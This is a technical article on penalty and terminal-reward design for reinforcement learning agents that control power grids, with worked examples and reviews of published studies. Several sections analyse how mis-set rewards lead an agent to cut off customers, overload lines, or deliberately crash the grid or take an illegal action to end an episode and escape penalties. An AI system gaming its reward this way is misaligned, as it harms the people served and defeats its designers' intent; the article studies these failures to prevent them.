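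In practice, researchers often find a weight by trial and error. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) uses an exact penalty with a constant weight of 5, because the largest multiplier is intractable to estimate and 5 worked across its tasks. Searching can take a lot of compute. In one example from Ramirez and colleagues, bisection takes seven complete training runs to find an acceptable weight for a neural network that must reach a set level of sparsity.

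They also make an argument about accountability that applies well to power grids. An outsider can check a stated limit of 100 MW, and raising it to 150 MW is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight from 40 to 25 has the same effect in the two-plant example, but it looks like routine tuning.

### Overloading the line or cutting off customers

An agent that can shed load has a third way to deal with the last 50 MW of demand. Let s be the penalty for each megawatt-hour of demand it leaves unserved. Each additional megawatt-hour then costs €50 if the local plant supplies it, 20 + w if the agent overloads the line, and s if it sheds load, and the agent picks the cheapest option.

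A shedding weight below 50 therefore makes cutting off customers cheaper than running the local plant. With s = 45 and w = 40, the agent sheds 50 MW at a cost of €4,250 an hour, compared with €4,500 for serving everyone. A designer can easily set such a weight by accident when rescaling the terms of a reward and losing track of what one unit is worth in euros.

If the local plant fails, only overloading and shedding remain, and the agent overloads the line whenever 20 + w is below s.

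| Overload weight w | Shedding weight s | Local plant available | Local plant failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 45 | Sheds | Sheds |
| 20 | 3,500 | Overloads | Overloads |
| 40 | 3,500 | Runs the local plant | Overloads |
| 5,000 | 3,500 | Runs the local plant | Sheds |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | Runs the local plant | Overloads |

A penalty weight of 40 is enough on an ordinary day but about a hundred times too small in the emergency. The shadow-price rule still holds, but avoiding an overload now means shedding load, so the line's shadow price rises from €30 to s − 20. A designer who tests the agent only in hours when every plant is working will not notice the problem.

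Overloading the line can be reasonable here. Grid2Op tolerates an overload for two steps, and an operator might accept a slightly overloaded line for ten minutes while another plant starts up. At 150 per cent loading, though, protection soon disconnects the line, and the city loses all 150 MW instead of 50. A simulator that continues past the current step includes this later loss in the agent's return. A one-step environment leaves it out, so the overload weight has to account for all the later consequences.

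Designers can also leave some violations out of the reward and record them separately. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmark environments for safe reinforcement learning, includes one in which the agent decides which power plants to switch on. Its reward deducts generation costs, load shedding and shortfalls in reserve capacity, while violations of line capacities and of the plants' ramping limits go into a separate cost signal. An algorithm that optimizes only the reward can therefore overload lines without reducing its reward. In the suite's environment for planning new plants and lines, unmet demand goes into the separate cost signal instead, so only the first environment's reward sets a trade-off between unserved demand and monetary cost.

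### Rare disasters

An agent normally maximises its expected return, so it weighs each penalty by its probability. Suppose that running the grid without a safety margin saves €100 per step but adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a blackout. On average, the agent gains by running without the margin unless the penalty for a blackout is more than €100,000.

A risk of 1 in 1,000 sounds small, but a week has 2,016 five-minute steps, and the chance of getting through all of them without a blackout is about 13 per cent. On average, this agent would black out the city every three and a half days and save about €100,000 in between. (The calculation leaves out the rewards that the agent misses after an episode ends, which can raise or lower the effective penalty.)

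A larger penalty lowers the blackout risk that the agent accepts, but not to zero. If a blackout leaves 150 MW unserved for one hour and the reward deducts €10,000 per megawatt-hour, the penalty is €1.5 million. Breaking the limit to save €100 per step then still pays if the risk of a blackout is below 1 in 15,000 per step, or roughly one blackout every 52 days with five-minute steps.

Ordinary overloads have the same problem when the agent has to act under uncertainty. For example, hot weather might lower the line's limit from 100 MW to 90 MW in one hour out of ten, and the agent might have to set the remote plant's output before it knows the temperature. Choosing 100 MW over 90 MW saves €300 every hour and causes a 10 MW overload one hour in ten, so the expected penalty is w euros an hour. To deter this, the weight has to exceed 300, which is ten times the shadow price. In general, the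 required weight is the shadow price divided by the probability that the violation occurs.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) show in *Safe Value Functions* that, in general, designers can't choose a penalty that produces an acceptable level of risk, such as one blackout in ten years. In their example, an agent can stay safe for a reward of 0 or take an action that earns 1 and leads to failure. The risk limit allows it to take the unsafe action 10 per cent of the time. The best policy always takes the unsafe action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions is equally good, including the policy that always fails. They conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to problems that allow some risk. Power grid control is such a problem, because storms and equipment faults can cause a blackout under any policy.

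### Penalties that arrive late

Discounting shrinks a penalty further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty one day (288 steps) away is reduced to 5.5 per cent of its value. To deter an action that saves €1,000 now but is certain to cause a blackout a day later, the blackout penalty must therefore exceed about €18,000, or about €327,000 if the blackout is two days away.

If the agent saves €100 at every step of that day, it saves €28,800 in total before discounting. The penalty comes later than most of the savings and is discounted more heavily, so it has to be about €171,000 to outweigh them, almost six times the amount saved.

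Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a sufficient penalty for the general case. They assume that once failure has become unavoidable, it happens within H steps, and that the agent then receives −C at every later step forever. A best policy never takes an unsafe action if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest ordinary rewards. The argument compares the best an unsafe policy could do, collecting r_max until it fails, with the worst a safe policy could do, collecting r_min forever.

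For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.11 if failure follows within 10 steps, and 17 if it can take a day. These thresholds look small because the penalty applies at every step from failure onward. The equivalent single penalty at the moment of failure is C/(1 − γ), or about 11 and 1,700. A designer who uses C from the formula as a one-off game-over penalty would therefore set it a hundred times too low.

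Massiani and colleagues also find that a finite one-off penalty is enough, as long as the system is deterministic and unavoidable failures happen within a bounded time. The penalty needed to guarantee safety grows exponentially with the time to failure relative to how far ahead the agent effectively looks. In their simulation of a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of range, a reward of 1 for being near the right altitude required a penalty of 111. That reward did not depend on the satellite's speed, so the agent could collect it even when already on a path to failure. When they rewarded the satellite only for reaching its proper resting point, any penalty above zero was enough.

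A grid agent is in a similar position if it can keep saving money after a collapse has become inevitable. A badly overloaded line in Grid2Op trips within minutes, so discounting hardly matters. But if an agent drains its batteries at noon and needs them for the evening peak, the consequence comes 70 or 80 steps later, and discounting cuts the penalty's value by about half.

Massiani and colleagues suggest penalising the first bad state when one leads to another. On a grid, the designer would penalise the overload or the empty battery as well as the blackout that follows. The agent then receives a penalty almost at once, so the designer doesn't have to increase it to make up for the delay. But this method also penalises overloads that would have passed harmlessly.

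### The prices that grid operators use

Grid operators and regulators also have to price the same violations. For unserved demand, they use the value of lost load, an estimate of what uninterrupted supply is worth to consumers per megawatt-hour. According to ACER (2024), the EU agency for cooperation between energy regulators, this value is mainly used to decide how much new capacity a country should build. The country should add capacity up to the point where the cost of more capacity equals the benefit of fewer disconnections.

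Estimates of the value of lost load are large. MISO runs the grid in much of the central United States. In April 2025, Cook (2025) reported in *FERC Approves Increase in MISO Value of Lost Load to $10K* that the federal energy regulator, FERC, had allowed MISO to raise its value from $3,500 to $10,000 per megawatt-hour by early autumn. The L2RPN score charges for undelivered energy at the market price. If that price is $50 per megawatt-hour, MISO's new value is 200 times as high.

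The estimates are also uncertain. The choice of estimation method alone can change the result fivefold, according to ACER's *Security EU Electricity supply 2024* (2024). ACER's *PC 2026 E 04 Evaluation of responses* (2026) again notes that estimates vary considerably between countries, partly because countries apply the common method inconsistently. The European Commission has since mandated ACER to provide values itself.

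Such a revision can change what an agent does. In the two-plant example in dollars, with an overload weight of 5,000 and a failed local plant, the agent sheds load under MISO's old value but overloads the line under the new one, as the last two rows of the table show. A designer who updates the shedding weight to the latest official figure therefore has to check the overload weight too.

Line limits also have official prices. The software that schedules power plants can relax some limits, because on some days no dispatch satisfies them all. The Californian grid operator's *Business Practice Manual Market Operations* (CAISO, 2025) mentions penalty prices that determine when the software will relax a transmission limit. The two-plant rule applies here: if the penalty price were, for example, $1,000 per megawatt-hour, the software would buy local power at up to $1,020 before it sent more than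 100 MW over the line.

Operators set these prices in public. CAISO's *Section 27 California ISO Markets and Processes* (2026), part of its tariff, has a separate section on scheduling and pricing parameters. Public prices can still be flawed, and RTO Insider's *FERC Approves CAISO Intertie Penalty Price Revisions* reports that CAISO had to correct a defect in how it set the penalty prices for lines to neighbouring grids. CAISO is still revising its rules for pricing power when supply is scarce, with a decision tentatively due on 20 October 2026, according to Friedrich (2026), in *BOSR Update*. But a tariff change needs a regulator's approval, whereas a researcher can change a reward weight by editing the code.

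### Why a huge weight is not a free remedy

Massiani and colleagues prove that, for a limit the agent can always respect, raising a sufficient penalty further does no harm to the best policy. In theory, a designer could therefore set the weight for every such limit to a million. But the agent has to find the best policy from noisy samples, and a very large penalty can make that harder.

In the two-plant example, a weight of 10,000 makes the penalty for a 50 MW overload €500,000 an hour, while the cheapest and most expensive secure dispatches differ by only €3,000. If the designer rescales the rewards so that the largest penalty equals 1, the rewards for secure dispatches differ by at most 0.006. A neural network that predicts rewards with an error of 0.01 can't distinguish a cheap secure dispatch from an expensive one.

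Large weights also destabilise the updates. Suppose the agent adjusts the remote plant's output by 0.01 MW for every euro of slope in the reward. Below the limit, the slope is 30, so the output rises by 0.3 MW per update. Just above the limit, a weight of 40 lowers the output by 0.1 MW, but a weight of 10,000 lowers it by almost 100 MW, and the agent needs more than 300 updates to return. Real training algorithms usually limit the size of their updates, which reduces this effect. Even so, *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) reports that a large penalty is prone to rapid oscillations and frequent violations, while a small one always leads to serious violations. Its penalty is the square of the shortfall in the probability of staying safe.

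*CSPO* names two further effects, noisier gradients and overly conservative behaviour. Both follow from the random variation that agents add to their actions to explore. If the actual output varies evenly by up to 5 MW around the agent's target, the best target is the one at which the probability of an overload, times the weight w, equals 30. For w = 300, the best target is 96 MW, and one try in ten overloads the line. For w = 10,000, it is just above 95 MW, so the agent gives up almost 5 MW of cheap power to avoid overloads. While the agent is still learning and aims at 100 MW, it can overload the line by up to 5 MW, and the resulting penalty of up to €50,000 in a single sample can outweigh everything else in the batch. For w = 40, which was sufficient for a precise agent, the best target for an agent that explores is 102.5 MW, so the weight is too small to keep it within the limit.

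A milder form of the same conflict arises in conventional solvers. *Comparative Evaluation of SDP, SOCP, and QC Convex Relaxations* (2026) scales the penalty coefficients in its OPF problem to the size of the economic objective, to penalize violations heavily without making the calculation unstable.

Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest sufficient penalty. They cite a benchmark on simulated robots in which simple penalties produced policies that respected the constraints, and did better than some algorithms built for constrained problems. But the smallest sufficient penalty is hard to know in advance. *ROSARL* (2023) finds that it depends on the size of the problem and on how much control the agent has over what happens next, so a penalty that works on a grid of 14 substations may be too small on one of 118.

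The proofs also assume that the agent can represent the value of every state exactly, which a neural network can't do because an update for an unsafe state also shifts its estimates for similar safe states. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety in that case. For a trained grid agent, the penalty weight therefore has to be at least the shadow price, and the designer can find out how much higher to set it only through training runs.

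## What happened when researchers varied the penalty weights?

Few power-grid studies have varied the penalty weight while keeping everything else the same. In one that did, Wolgast and Nieße trained agents on two optimal power flow tasks and compared four versions of the reward.

### Two tasks with opposite trade-offs

In the voltage control task, the agent sets the reactive power of five generators on a low-voltage grid with 59 nodes. It must minimise the cost of energy losses plus a charge that grows with the square of the reactive power. In the economic dispatch task, it sets the output of 42 generators on a high-voltage grid with 372 nodes and must minimise the cost of generation. Both tasks limit voltages, line loadings and the exchange of power with the neighbouring grid.

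Before any training, Wolgast and Nieße took 1,000 random actions in random grid states and compared each action's cost with its total violations. The correlation was +0.78 in voltage control, where cheaper actions tended to violate grid limits less, and −0.42 in economic dispatch, where they tended to violate them more.

The formulas may explain this. In voltage control, a random action often produces or absorbs much more reactive power than the grid needs, and the surplus both costs money and pushes voltages out of their band. In economic dispatch, the objective charges for local generation but not for imported power, which a separate limit forbids. An agent that turns every generator down to zero therefore imports the entire demand at zero cost, and only the penalty gives it a reason to generate anything.

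Most random actions are far from the best solution, though, and the correlation can look different close to it.

### Ten times the penalty

Wolgast and Nieße compared a default summation reward with three variants. The default used a penalty weight of 500 in voltage control and 10,000 in economic dispatch, and the first variant multiplied these weights by ten. The other two were replacement rewards, which count cost only when every limit holds. One used the mean offset and the other used the worst-case offset.

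The researchers used DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, to train ten agents per variant. Each agent trained for one million steps in voltage control or two million in economic dispatch. They then tested every agent on the same 6,720 unseen grid states. A state counted as invalid if the agent broke any limit. For the valid states, they measured how far the agent's cost was from a conventional solver's.

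The results for economic dispatch were:

| Reward | Invalid test states | Cost in valid states |
|---|---|---|
| Summation, weight 10,000 | Most | Closest to the solver |
| Summation, weight 100,000 | 0.126% | Further from the solver than with the mean offset |
| Replacement, mean offset | 0.097% | Closer to the solver than with weight 100,000 |
| Replacement, worst-case offset | Fewest, except for two runs with 26% and 69% | Furthest from the solver |

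The difference between 0.126 and 0.097 per cent is only two test states, so agents trained with these two rewards respected the limits about equally well. Replacement with the mean offset was better because it led to clearly lower costs and less variation between runs.

Raising the penalty weight tenfold seems to have removed most of the violations. In a separate experiment with the default weight, agents that also received voltages and line loadings as inputs left 1.24 per cent of the states invalid, and the extra inputs made little difference to performance.

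In voltage control, the summation reward with a tenfold penalty weight did better than the replacement reward with the mean offset on both cost and violations. Wolgast and Nieße attribute this to the correlation between cost and validity. When low-cost actions also tend to be valid, the cost term helps the agent find valid states, but the replacement reward omits that term until the agent satisfies every limit. In economic dispatch, the cost term pushes the agent towards invalid states, so omitting it until the agent satisfies the limits helps. Voltage control still had a trade-off, though, because the default weight gave the lowest cost error and the most violations, as it did in economic dispatch.

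The worst-case offset is hard to recommend because two of the ten runs failed. Even if the other eight agents never broke a limit, the average over all ten would be 9.5 per cent invalid. A designer who trains ten agents can test each one and discard the failures, but a grid company that retrains a single agent every month would face a one-in-five risk of failure each time, judging by this small sample.

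The comparison has some weaknesses. Multiplying the weight by ten also makes the rewards numerically larger, which changes how a neural network learns, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving violations higher priority. In the invalid share, a line at 100.1 per cent of its limit counts the same as one at 150 per cent. Two weights per task are also too few to tell where a further increase would stop helping.

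### Letting a search program choose the weights

In their follow-up, *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design*, Wolgast and Nieße dealt with the problem of scale by rescaling both parts of the reward to the same spread:

R = (1 − β)Ĵ + βP̂

Ĵ is the rescaled objective and P̂ the rescaled penalty, both negative when things go badly, and β is the penalty weight, between 0.01 and 0.99. Four more settings shape the reward:

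- a bonus for every valid state;
- a fixed deduction for every invalid state;
- the share of the objective that still counts in an invalid state, where 1 gives summation and 0 gives replacement;
- an option to subtract the value that the objective had before the agent acted.

The last option subtracts costs that the agent can't influence. Losses are high on a cold evening whatever the agent does, and without the subtraction they hide the effect of its action.

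A search program proposed a complete design, including the training data and the agent's inputs. Wolgast and Nieße trained three DDPG agents on it for 40,000 steps each, and the program used the agents' results to propose the next design. It tried 100 designs for each of five tasks, which took 1,500 training runs. Because the search had two goals, it produced a Pareto front, the set of designs that no other design beats on both cost and violations. For comparison, they also tested the design recommended in their earlier study with five values of β from 0.1 to 0.9.

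In economic dispatch, the automated designs beat all five manual versions on both goals. In voltage control, they did so by several standard deviations. In two other tasks, running a reactive power market and maximising renewable output, they matched or beat the manual versions.

The fifth task was to relieve the grid by shedding load as cheaply as possible. The manual design kept costs low but broke many limits, and changing β made almost no difference. The automated design with the fewest violations found 7 per cent more valid solutions than the conventional solver. Wolgast and Nieße attribute this to the training data, because the better designs used more randomly generated grid states. That seems plausible, because an agent that rarely encounters a stressed grid in training rarely receives the penalty, so it can't learn much from it at any weight.

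For a longer test, the researchers averaged the settings of the five best designs for each of two tasks. The resulting β was 0.54 for economic dispatch and 0.16 for voltage control, close to the best manual values of 0.5 and 0.1. One unit of rescaled violation therefore counted 1.17 times as much as one unit of rescaled cost in economic dispatch, and 0.19 times as much in voltage control. This fits the earlier correlations, since an agent needs a larger penalty to respect limits when breaking them saves money.

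The average of 0.54 is weak evidence by itself, because five values picked at random from the search range would also average about 0.5. An average of 0.16 is much less likely to occur by chance.

The bonus and the fixed deduction add a further penalty for crossing a limit, however small the violation. Excluding the setting that scales down the objective in invalid states, this added penalty equaled about 2.3 standard deviations of cost in economic dispatch and 0.3 in voltage control. A designer who copied only β from these designs would leave out a large part of the penalty.

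Wolgast and Nieße then trained ten new agents per design for 500,000 steps. With DDPG, the automated designs beat the manual ones on both goals in both tasks. But the weights had been tuned to DDPG as well as to the grid, and the results were different with SAC, another common algorithm. SAC agents trained on the automated designs complied almost perfectly with the limits in economic dispatch, but had the highest costs of all the combinations tested. In voltage control, they varied widely in how often they broke limits.

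The improvement over the manual design can't be credited to the reward alone, because the search also changed the training data and inputs. Across all five tasks, a higher penalty weight (β) was associated with fewer violations and higher costs. Subtracting the initial objective and scaling actions to the currently available range were associated with better results on nearly every criterion. It therefore seems that the penalty weight mainly sets the trade-off between cost and violations, while other design decisions can improve both.

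### The weights in RL2Grid

Marchesini and colleagues used a simpler search to set the reward weights for RL2Grid, trying 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for each of the three terms. They chose 0.1 for survival and 0.3 for line loading. For economic cost, they chose 0.3 in the topology tasks and 0.6 in the redispatch tasks.

The researchers' supplement lists the values they tried and the ones they chose, but not the score for each. Readers can't tell whether the chosen weights were clearly better or just slightly ahead in a noisy comparison. The chosen survival weight is the lowest value tried and the chosen redispatch cost weight is the highest, so better values may lie outside the range. The researchers also chose the lowest of three discount factors, 0.9, which reduces a reward one hour away to 28 per cent of its value. Anyone who copies the weights but uses a higher discount factor will give later penalties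 much more influence.

Marchesini and colleagues used the same penalty weights for grids of 14 to 118 substations. With topology actions and the standard algorithm PPO, agents kept the smallest grid running for 74 per cent of the month on average, but the three larger test grids for only 4 to 7 per cent. The weights may not be the cause of this gap, because most of the larger grids also had simulated attacks on their lines, and there were no separately tuned weights to compare against.

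Marchesini and colleagues also tested a version of PPO that adjusts its own penalty weights during training. The designer sets an allowed total of violations, and the algorithm raises the weight while the agent exceeds that total and lowers it otherwise. On the 14-substation grid, these agents did badly at keeping the grid running and had worse overloads than agents without the constraint. The researchers suspect that the constraint made the whole task harder to learn. The settings may also have contributed, but the paper reports them inconsistently. The supplement gives an allowed total of 0 for overloads and 50 for unserved demand and islands, while the main text gives 0 for unserved demand and islands.

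### Too much penalty makes a storage agent timid

In *Optimal Planning of Hybrid Energy Storage Systems using Curtailed Renewable Energy*, Kang, Kang and colleagues (2022) varied the penalty for an agent that stores surplus wind and solar power in California. Every hour, the agent decides how much to charge or discharge a 1,500 MWh battery and how much power to send to a plant that makes hydrogen. Its reward is the hourly profit minus a penalty factor times the size of any "overaction", an order to charge the battery beyond full or discharge it below its minimum.

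As the penalty factor rose, the number of overactions fell steadily. The agent gave excessively large orders when the factor was low, but became passive and left surplus energy unused when it was high. Profit first rose with the factor and then fell. Kang and colleagues chose a factor of 100, where profit was high and overactions were few.

A penalty on impossible orders can increase profit, probably because it helps the agent learn to use the battery well. The simulator trims these orders, so if the battery has room for 200 MWh, orders to charge 300 or 450 MWh have the same effect and earn the same profit. Penalizing the excess gives the 450 MWh order a lower reward, so the agent can learn that 300 MWh was closer to the right size.

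The fall in profit at high penalty factors probably comes from training too. PPO, the algorithm used here, explores at random, so under a heavy penalty it learns to keep the battery's charge well away from full or empty.

With the chosen factor, the agent earned 94 per cent of the best possible profit when it had a perfect forecast of the surplus energy, and 90 per cent when it had only past data. Over a simulated year of 8,784 hours, it still gave 204 impossible orders with the forecast and 244 without it. A real battery would therefore still need the trimming rule. Kang and colleagues describe the curve that rises and falls as "mean reward" in one sentence and as profit in the next. If the curve includes the penalty, part of its shape comes directly from the changing factor, and profit may peak at a different factor.

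### The shape of a voltage penalty

Solar panels can push the voltage on a local network above its limit at midday, and their inverters can correct this by producing or absorbing reactive power. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*, built a benchmark in which each inverter is an agent. It has three networks with 6 to 38 agents, and all of the agents share one reward:

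r = −(average voltage penalty) − α × (average reactive power)

The voltage should stay within 5 per cent of its nominal value. Reactive power stands in for power losses because it is easier to compute. Here α multiplies the cost instead of the violation, so a larger α makes the voltage penalty relatively weaker.

Wang and colleagues compared three penalty shapes. The L1 penalty grows in proportion to the deviation from nominal voltage, and the L2 penalty grows with the square of that deviation. The third, which they proposed and called the Bowl, is nearly flat around the nominal voltage and steep outside the permitted band.

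Suppose one extra unit of average reactive power moves every voltage 10 percentage points closer to nominal. With α = 0.01, that unit adds 0.01 to the penalty. Under the L1 shape, it also reduces the voltage penalty by 0.1 at any deviation, so the agents correct the voltage all the way to nominal, although anything within 5 per cent is acceptable. Under the L2 shape, a small correction reduces the voltage penalty by 0.2d per unit of reactive power, where d is the remaining deviation. The agents stop when this falls to 0.01, at a deviation of 5 per cent. With α = 0.02, they would stop at 10 per cent, well outside the acceptable band, while L1 agents would still correct the voltage fully.

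The L1 shape is therefore less sensitive to the weight but uses more reactive power than necessary. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a thesis that develops the same benchmark, warns that L1 wastes reactive power inside the safe range and that L2 may be slow to guide agents back into it. The Bowl should avoid both problems because its slope is steep at unsafe voltages and flattens at safe ones. The thesis also interprets the Bowl statistically, with voltages following a Gaussian distribution inside the safe range and a Laplace distribution outside it.

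Wang and colleagues concluded from their experiments that choosing an appropriate shape is important. The later paper *Temporal Prototype-Aware Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (2024) ran its main experiments on the same benchmark with all three shapes, and L1, rather than the Bowl, performed best in most of them. That study tested a new learning method, so its result may not hold for older algorithms, but it is still a reason to try the plain linear penalty before a more elaborate one.

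### What carries over to another grid

In economic dispatch, voltage control and battery storage, a higher penalty weight led to fewer violations and, beyond some point, to worse economic results. The specific weights don't carry over from one system to another. For the voltage benchmark, *Temporal Prototype-Aware Learning* followed the benchmark's own advice and set α, the weight on reactive power, to 0.01 on a network with 141 nodes and 0.1 on one with 322. Reactive power therefore counts ten times as much against the same voltage penalty on the larger network.

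Rescaling the reward helps with differences in units, but a rescaled weight still depends on the grid. In a plain summation reward, let k = β/(1 − β) be the weight of the rescaled penalty relative to the rescaled cost. If costs have a standard deviation of σ_J and violations one of σ_P, breaking a limit stops paying when

k > shadow price × σ_P / σ_J.

In the earlier two-plant example, the shadow price is €30 per megawatt. If random actions give costs with a standard deviation of €1,000 and overloads with a standard deviation of 20 MW, k has to exceed 0.6, which means β has to exceed 0.375. If the standard deviation of the overloads doubles, β has to exceed 0.545, although the shadow price is the same. A designer who moves to a new grid, or only generates training data differently, therefore has to check the weight again. The results with SAC show that the same is true when the algorithm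 changes.

Researchers can plot cost against violations for 1,000 random actions, without any training, to get an early hint of whether the two goals conflict, although Wolgast and Nieße have compared this hint with training results on only two tasks. Testing their five manually chosen weights ten times each took 50 training runs per task, while the automated search took 300. Trying a few weights first requires fewer runs and also reveals cases like the load-shedding task, where the weight hardly matters and the training data needs attention instead.

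## When does ending the episode early pay better than keeping the grid running?

A collapse stops every penalty that the agent would have received later. It also stops every later reward, so whether it pays depends on what the agent can expect from carrying on. Suppose the agent receives a terminal reward T if the grid collapses now, and rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on if it keeps the grid running for another N steps. Collapse pays better when

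T > r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … (N terms).

If every step brings the same reward r, the right-hand side equals r(1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ). If T is zero or negative, collapse can't yield a higher return than a run of positive rewards. The agent can gain from collapse only when it expects mostly negative rewards.

A designer can create that situation just by setting the reward to minus the running cost. In the earlier two-plant example, the secure dispatch costs €4,500 an hour, or €375 per five-minute step. With γ = 0.99, the discounted cost over a day is about €35,400. If a blackout carries no penalty, the agent's best policy is to cause one immediately. Serving the city for the day gives a higher return only if the blackout penalty is larger than about €35,400.

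### A small terminal penalty against a long overload

Under the maximum-loading reward, an agent facing a steady loading of 125 per cent receives 2 − 2 × 1.25 = −0.5 per step, for a discounted total of about −47 over a day of 288 steps with γ = 0.99. In the survey by van der Sar and colleagues, the agent Curriculum-2023 receives −10 for a game over and Binbinchen-2020 receives −300. An agent would get a higher return on such a day by collapsing the grid if the penalty were −10, but not if it were −300.

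The discount factor of 0.99 is an assumption here, and it matters a lot. The table shows the steady loading above which collapse pays better than a full day of operation:

| Discount factor | Terminal reward −10 | Terminal reward −300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 150% | 1,600% |
| 0.99 | 105% | 259% |
| 0.999 | 102% | 160% |

A lower discount factor reduces the agent's incentive to crash the grid, because the terminal penalty comes immediately and the running costs that crashing avoids come later. If the penalty arrived late, though, a lower discount factor would weaken it.

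This example is simplified, because Grid2Op would normally disconnect the line after about three steps. The grid would then either stabilise without it or collapse.

The agent has very little reason to crash the grid during a short overload if the grid might recover. Suppose the agent can keep the grid running for three steps at 125 per cent loading, after which the grid either collapses anyway or returns to 90 per cent and stays there, where the agent earns 1.1 per step. Even with a terminal penalty of only −10, keeping the grid running gives a higher expected return than crashing it if the chance of recovery is above about 1 per cent.

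If collapse is certain, the condition no longer depends on the number of remaining steps. Delaying the collapse by one step replaces T with r + γT, so collapsing immediately gives a higher return when T > r/(1 − γ). At 125 per cent loading, r/(1 − γ) is −50. For each step sooner that the grid collapses, the agent gains 0.4 points if T = −10 but loses 2.5 points if T = −300. A human operator could use the minutes before a collapse to call the neighbouring grid company, but an agent with the smaller penalty has a slight incentive to end the episode sooner.

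The steady overload could realistically occur in a simulator with line protection switched off, as it was at the start of Ramapuram Matavalam and colleagues' curriculum. Their agent probably still got more reward by keeping the grid running, because the reward adds up a score for every line. On a grid with 20 lines, 19 lines at half load add 8.55 points, while one line at 125 per cent subtracts only 0.3 in the first stage of the curriculum.

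The size of the grid can therefore determine whether the reward is positive or negative. On the overloaded four-substation ring, the A3C-2020 reward was −2.53 per step. That adds up to −239 over a day, which is worse than the game-over penalty of −200, so the agent scores higher if the grid collapses. But on a grid with 50 other lines at half load, the reward is still +25 when one line is at 125 per cent.

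Binbinchen-2020 also receives +500 for completing an episode. With γ = 0.99, that bonus is worth 28 points when one day remains and 1.5 points when two days remain, so for most of a week it gives the agent almost no incentive to keep the grid running. *PowRL* (2022) uses the same +500 and −300, and applies the −300 to any early end, whether from an illegal action or a blackout. Penalizing illegal actions is sensible because otherwise the agent could use one to escape further penalties at any time, without having to bring down the grid.

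### Keeping ordinary rewards positive

Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025) argue in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* that a grid reward should be mostly positive and never excessively negative, because the agent might otherwise learn to crash the system early and accept one negative reward rather than keep accumulating them.

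Their own reward is 0 for an illegal action or one that leaves the power-flow calculation without a solution. In all other cases it is

(maximum loss − actual loss) / maximum loss,

where the maximum loss is the value of all the power generated and the actual loss is the value of the power that doesn't reach consumers. The electricity price cancels, which leaves total consumption divided by total generation. With losses of 2 per cent, the agent receives 0.98 per step. A collapse ends that income, so the reward discourages blackouts without a terminal penalty.

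Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues trained agents on a grid of five substations with 20 week-long scenarios, two of which they kept for testing. An agent that never acts survives only three of the 20. The best agents trained against a simulated opponent that attacks lines. In 18 of the 20 scenarios, they needed on average about 0.1 million of the 6 million training steps before they completed the week every time. The reward therefore works on a small grid. But the experiments include no agent with a mostly negative reward for comparison, so they don't test the warning that such a reward can lead agents to crash the grid early.

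*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) adds an offset, C, to the reward. Each step of normal operation earns C minus the operating cost, and a blackout earns 0. C is the operating cost during a blackout, which is proportional to unserved demand, so every normal step earns a positive reward as long as running the grid costs less than a blackout.

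An offset has the same effect as a terminal penalty if the grid could otherwise run indefinitely. Adding C to each of the n steps before a collapse raises the return by

C(1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ) = C/(1 − γ) − γ^n C/(1 − γ).

The term C/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The remaining term equals the contribution to the return of a terminal reward of −C/(1 − γ) at step n. Adding 0.5 to every step of the maximum-loading reward is therefore equivalent to adding a terminal penalty of 50 when γ = 0.99.

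Grid2Op also includes a ready-made reward with the right signs, GameplayReward. According to RTE's documentation, it is negative for a game over, half as negative for breaking a rule, and positive otherwise.

### Making collapse the worst possible outcome

Gym-ANM is a framework for building simulated local distribution networks, in which an agent curtails wind and solar plants and operates batteries. Its rewards are mostly negative because they count energy losses and violations. Henry and Ernst (2021), in *Gym-ANM*, deal with the incentive to collapse by limiting how bad an ordinary step can be and then scaling the terminal penalty to match:

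- clip(−(ΔE + λφ)), for a normal step;
- −r_clip/(1 − γ), when the grid collapses;
- 0, for every step afterwards.

ΔE is the energy lost in the lines, in storage and through curtailment. φ measures violations of line and voltage limits, and λ is its penalty weight. The clip function limits values to the range from −r_clip to r_clip. A collapse means the power-flow equations have no solution.

The terminal penalty equals the worst possible return from keeping the grid running, −r_clip/(1 − γ), which the agent gets if it receives −r_clip at every step forever. Collapse can therefore never give a higher return than carrying on. Without the clipping that keeps ordinary rewards from falling below −r_clip, a severe enough overload could outweigh any fixed terminal penalty.

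Some agents are trained with a floor on the reward but no matching terminal penalty. Van der Sar and colleagues mention a competition team that described in its slides a cut-off at −10 to avoid "fear", although the published code doesn't include it. With γ = 0.99, the Gym-ANM rule requires a terminal penalty of 1,000 for a reward floor of −10 per step.

Henry and Ernst tested their reward on ANM6-Easy, a network with six nodes, two renewable plants, a battery and a charging garage for electric cars. Each step lasts 15 minutes. They set γ to 0.995, r_clip to 100 and λ to 1,000, so the penalty for a collapse is 20,000 points. With these settings, the reward is already at its floor once φ exceeds 0.1, so the agent loses nothing more by making the violation worse.

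The PPO and SAC agents each trained for three million steps with five random seeds. The baseline is a conventional controller that plans ahead with a simplified model of the grid. The table shows discounted returns over 3,000 steps, or about a month. The PPO and SAC figures average the best result from each training run, so they somewhat overstate the agents' performance.

| Controller | Discounted return |
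|---|---|
| Planning with perfect forecasts | −14.7 |
| SAC | −56.1 |
| PPO | −93.6 |
| Planning with constant forecasts | −129.1 |

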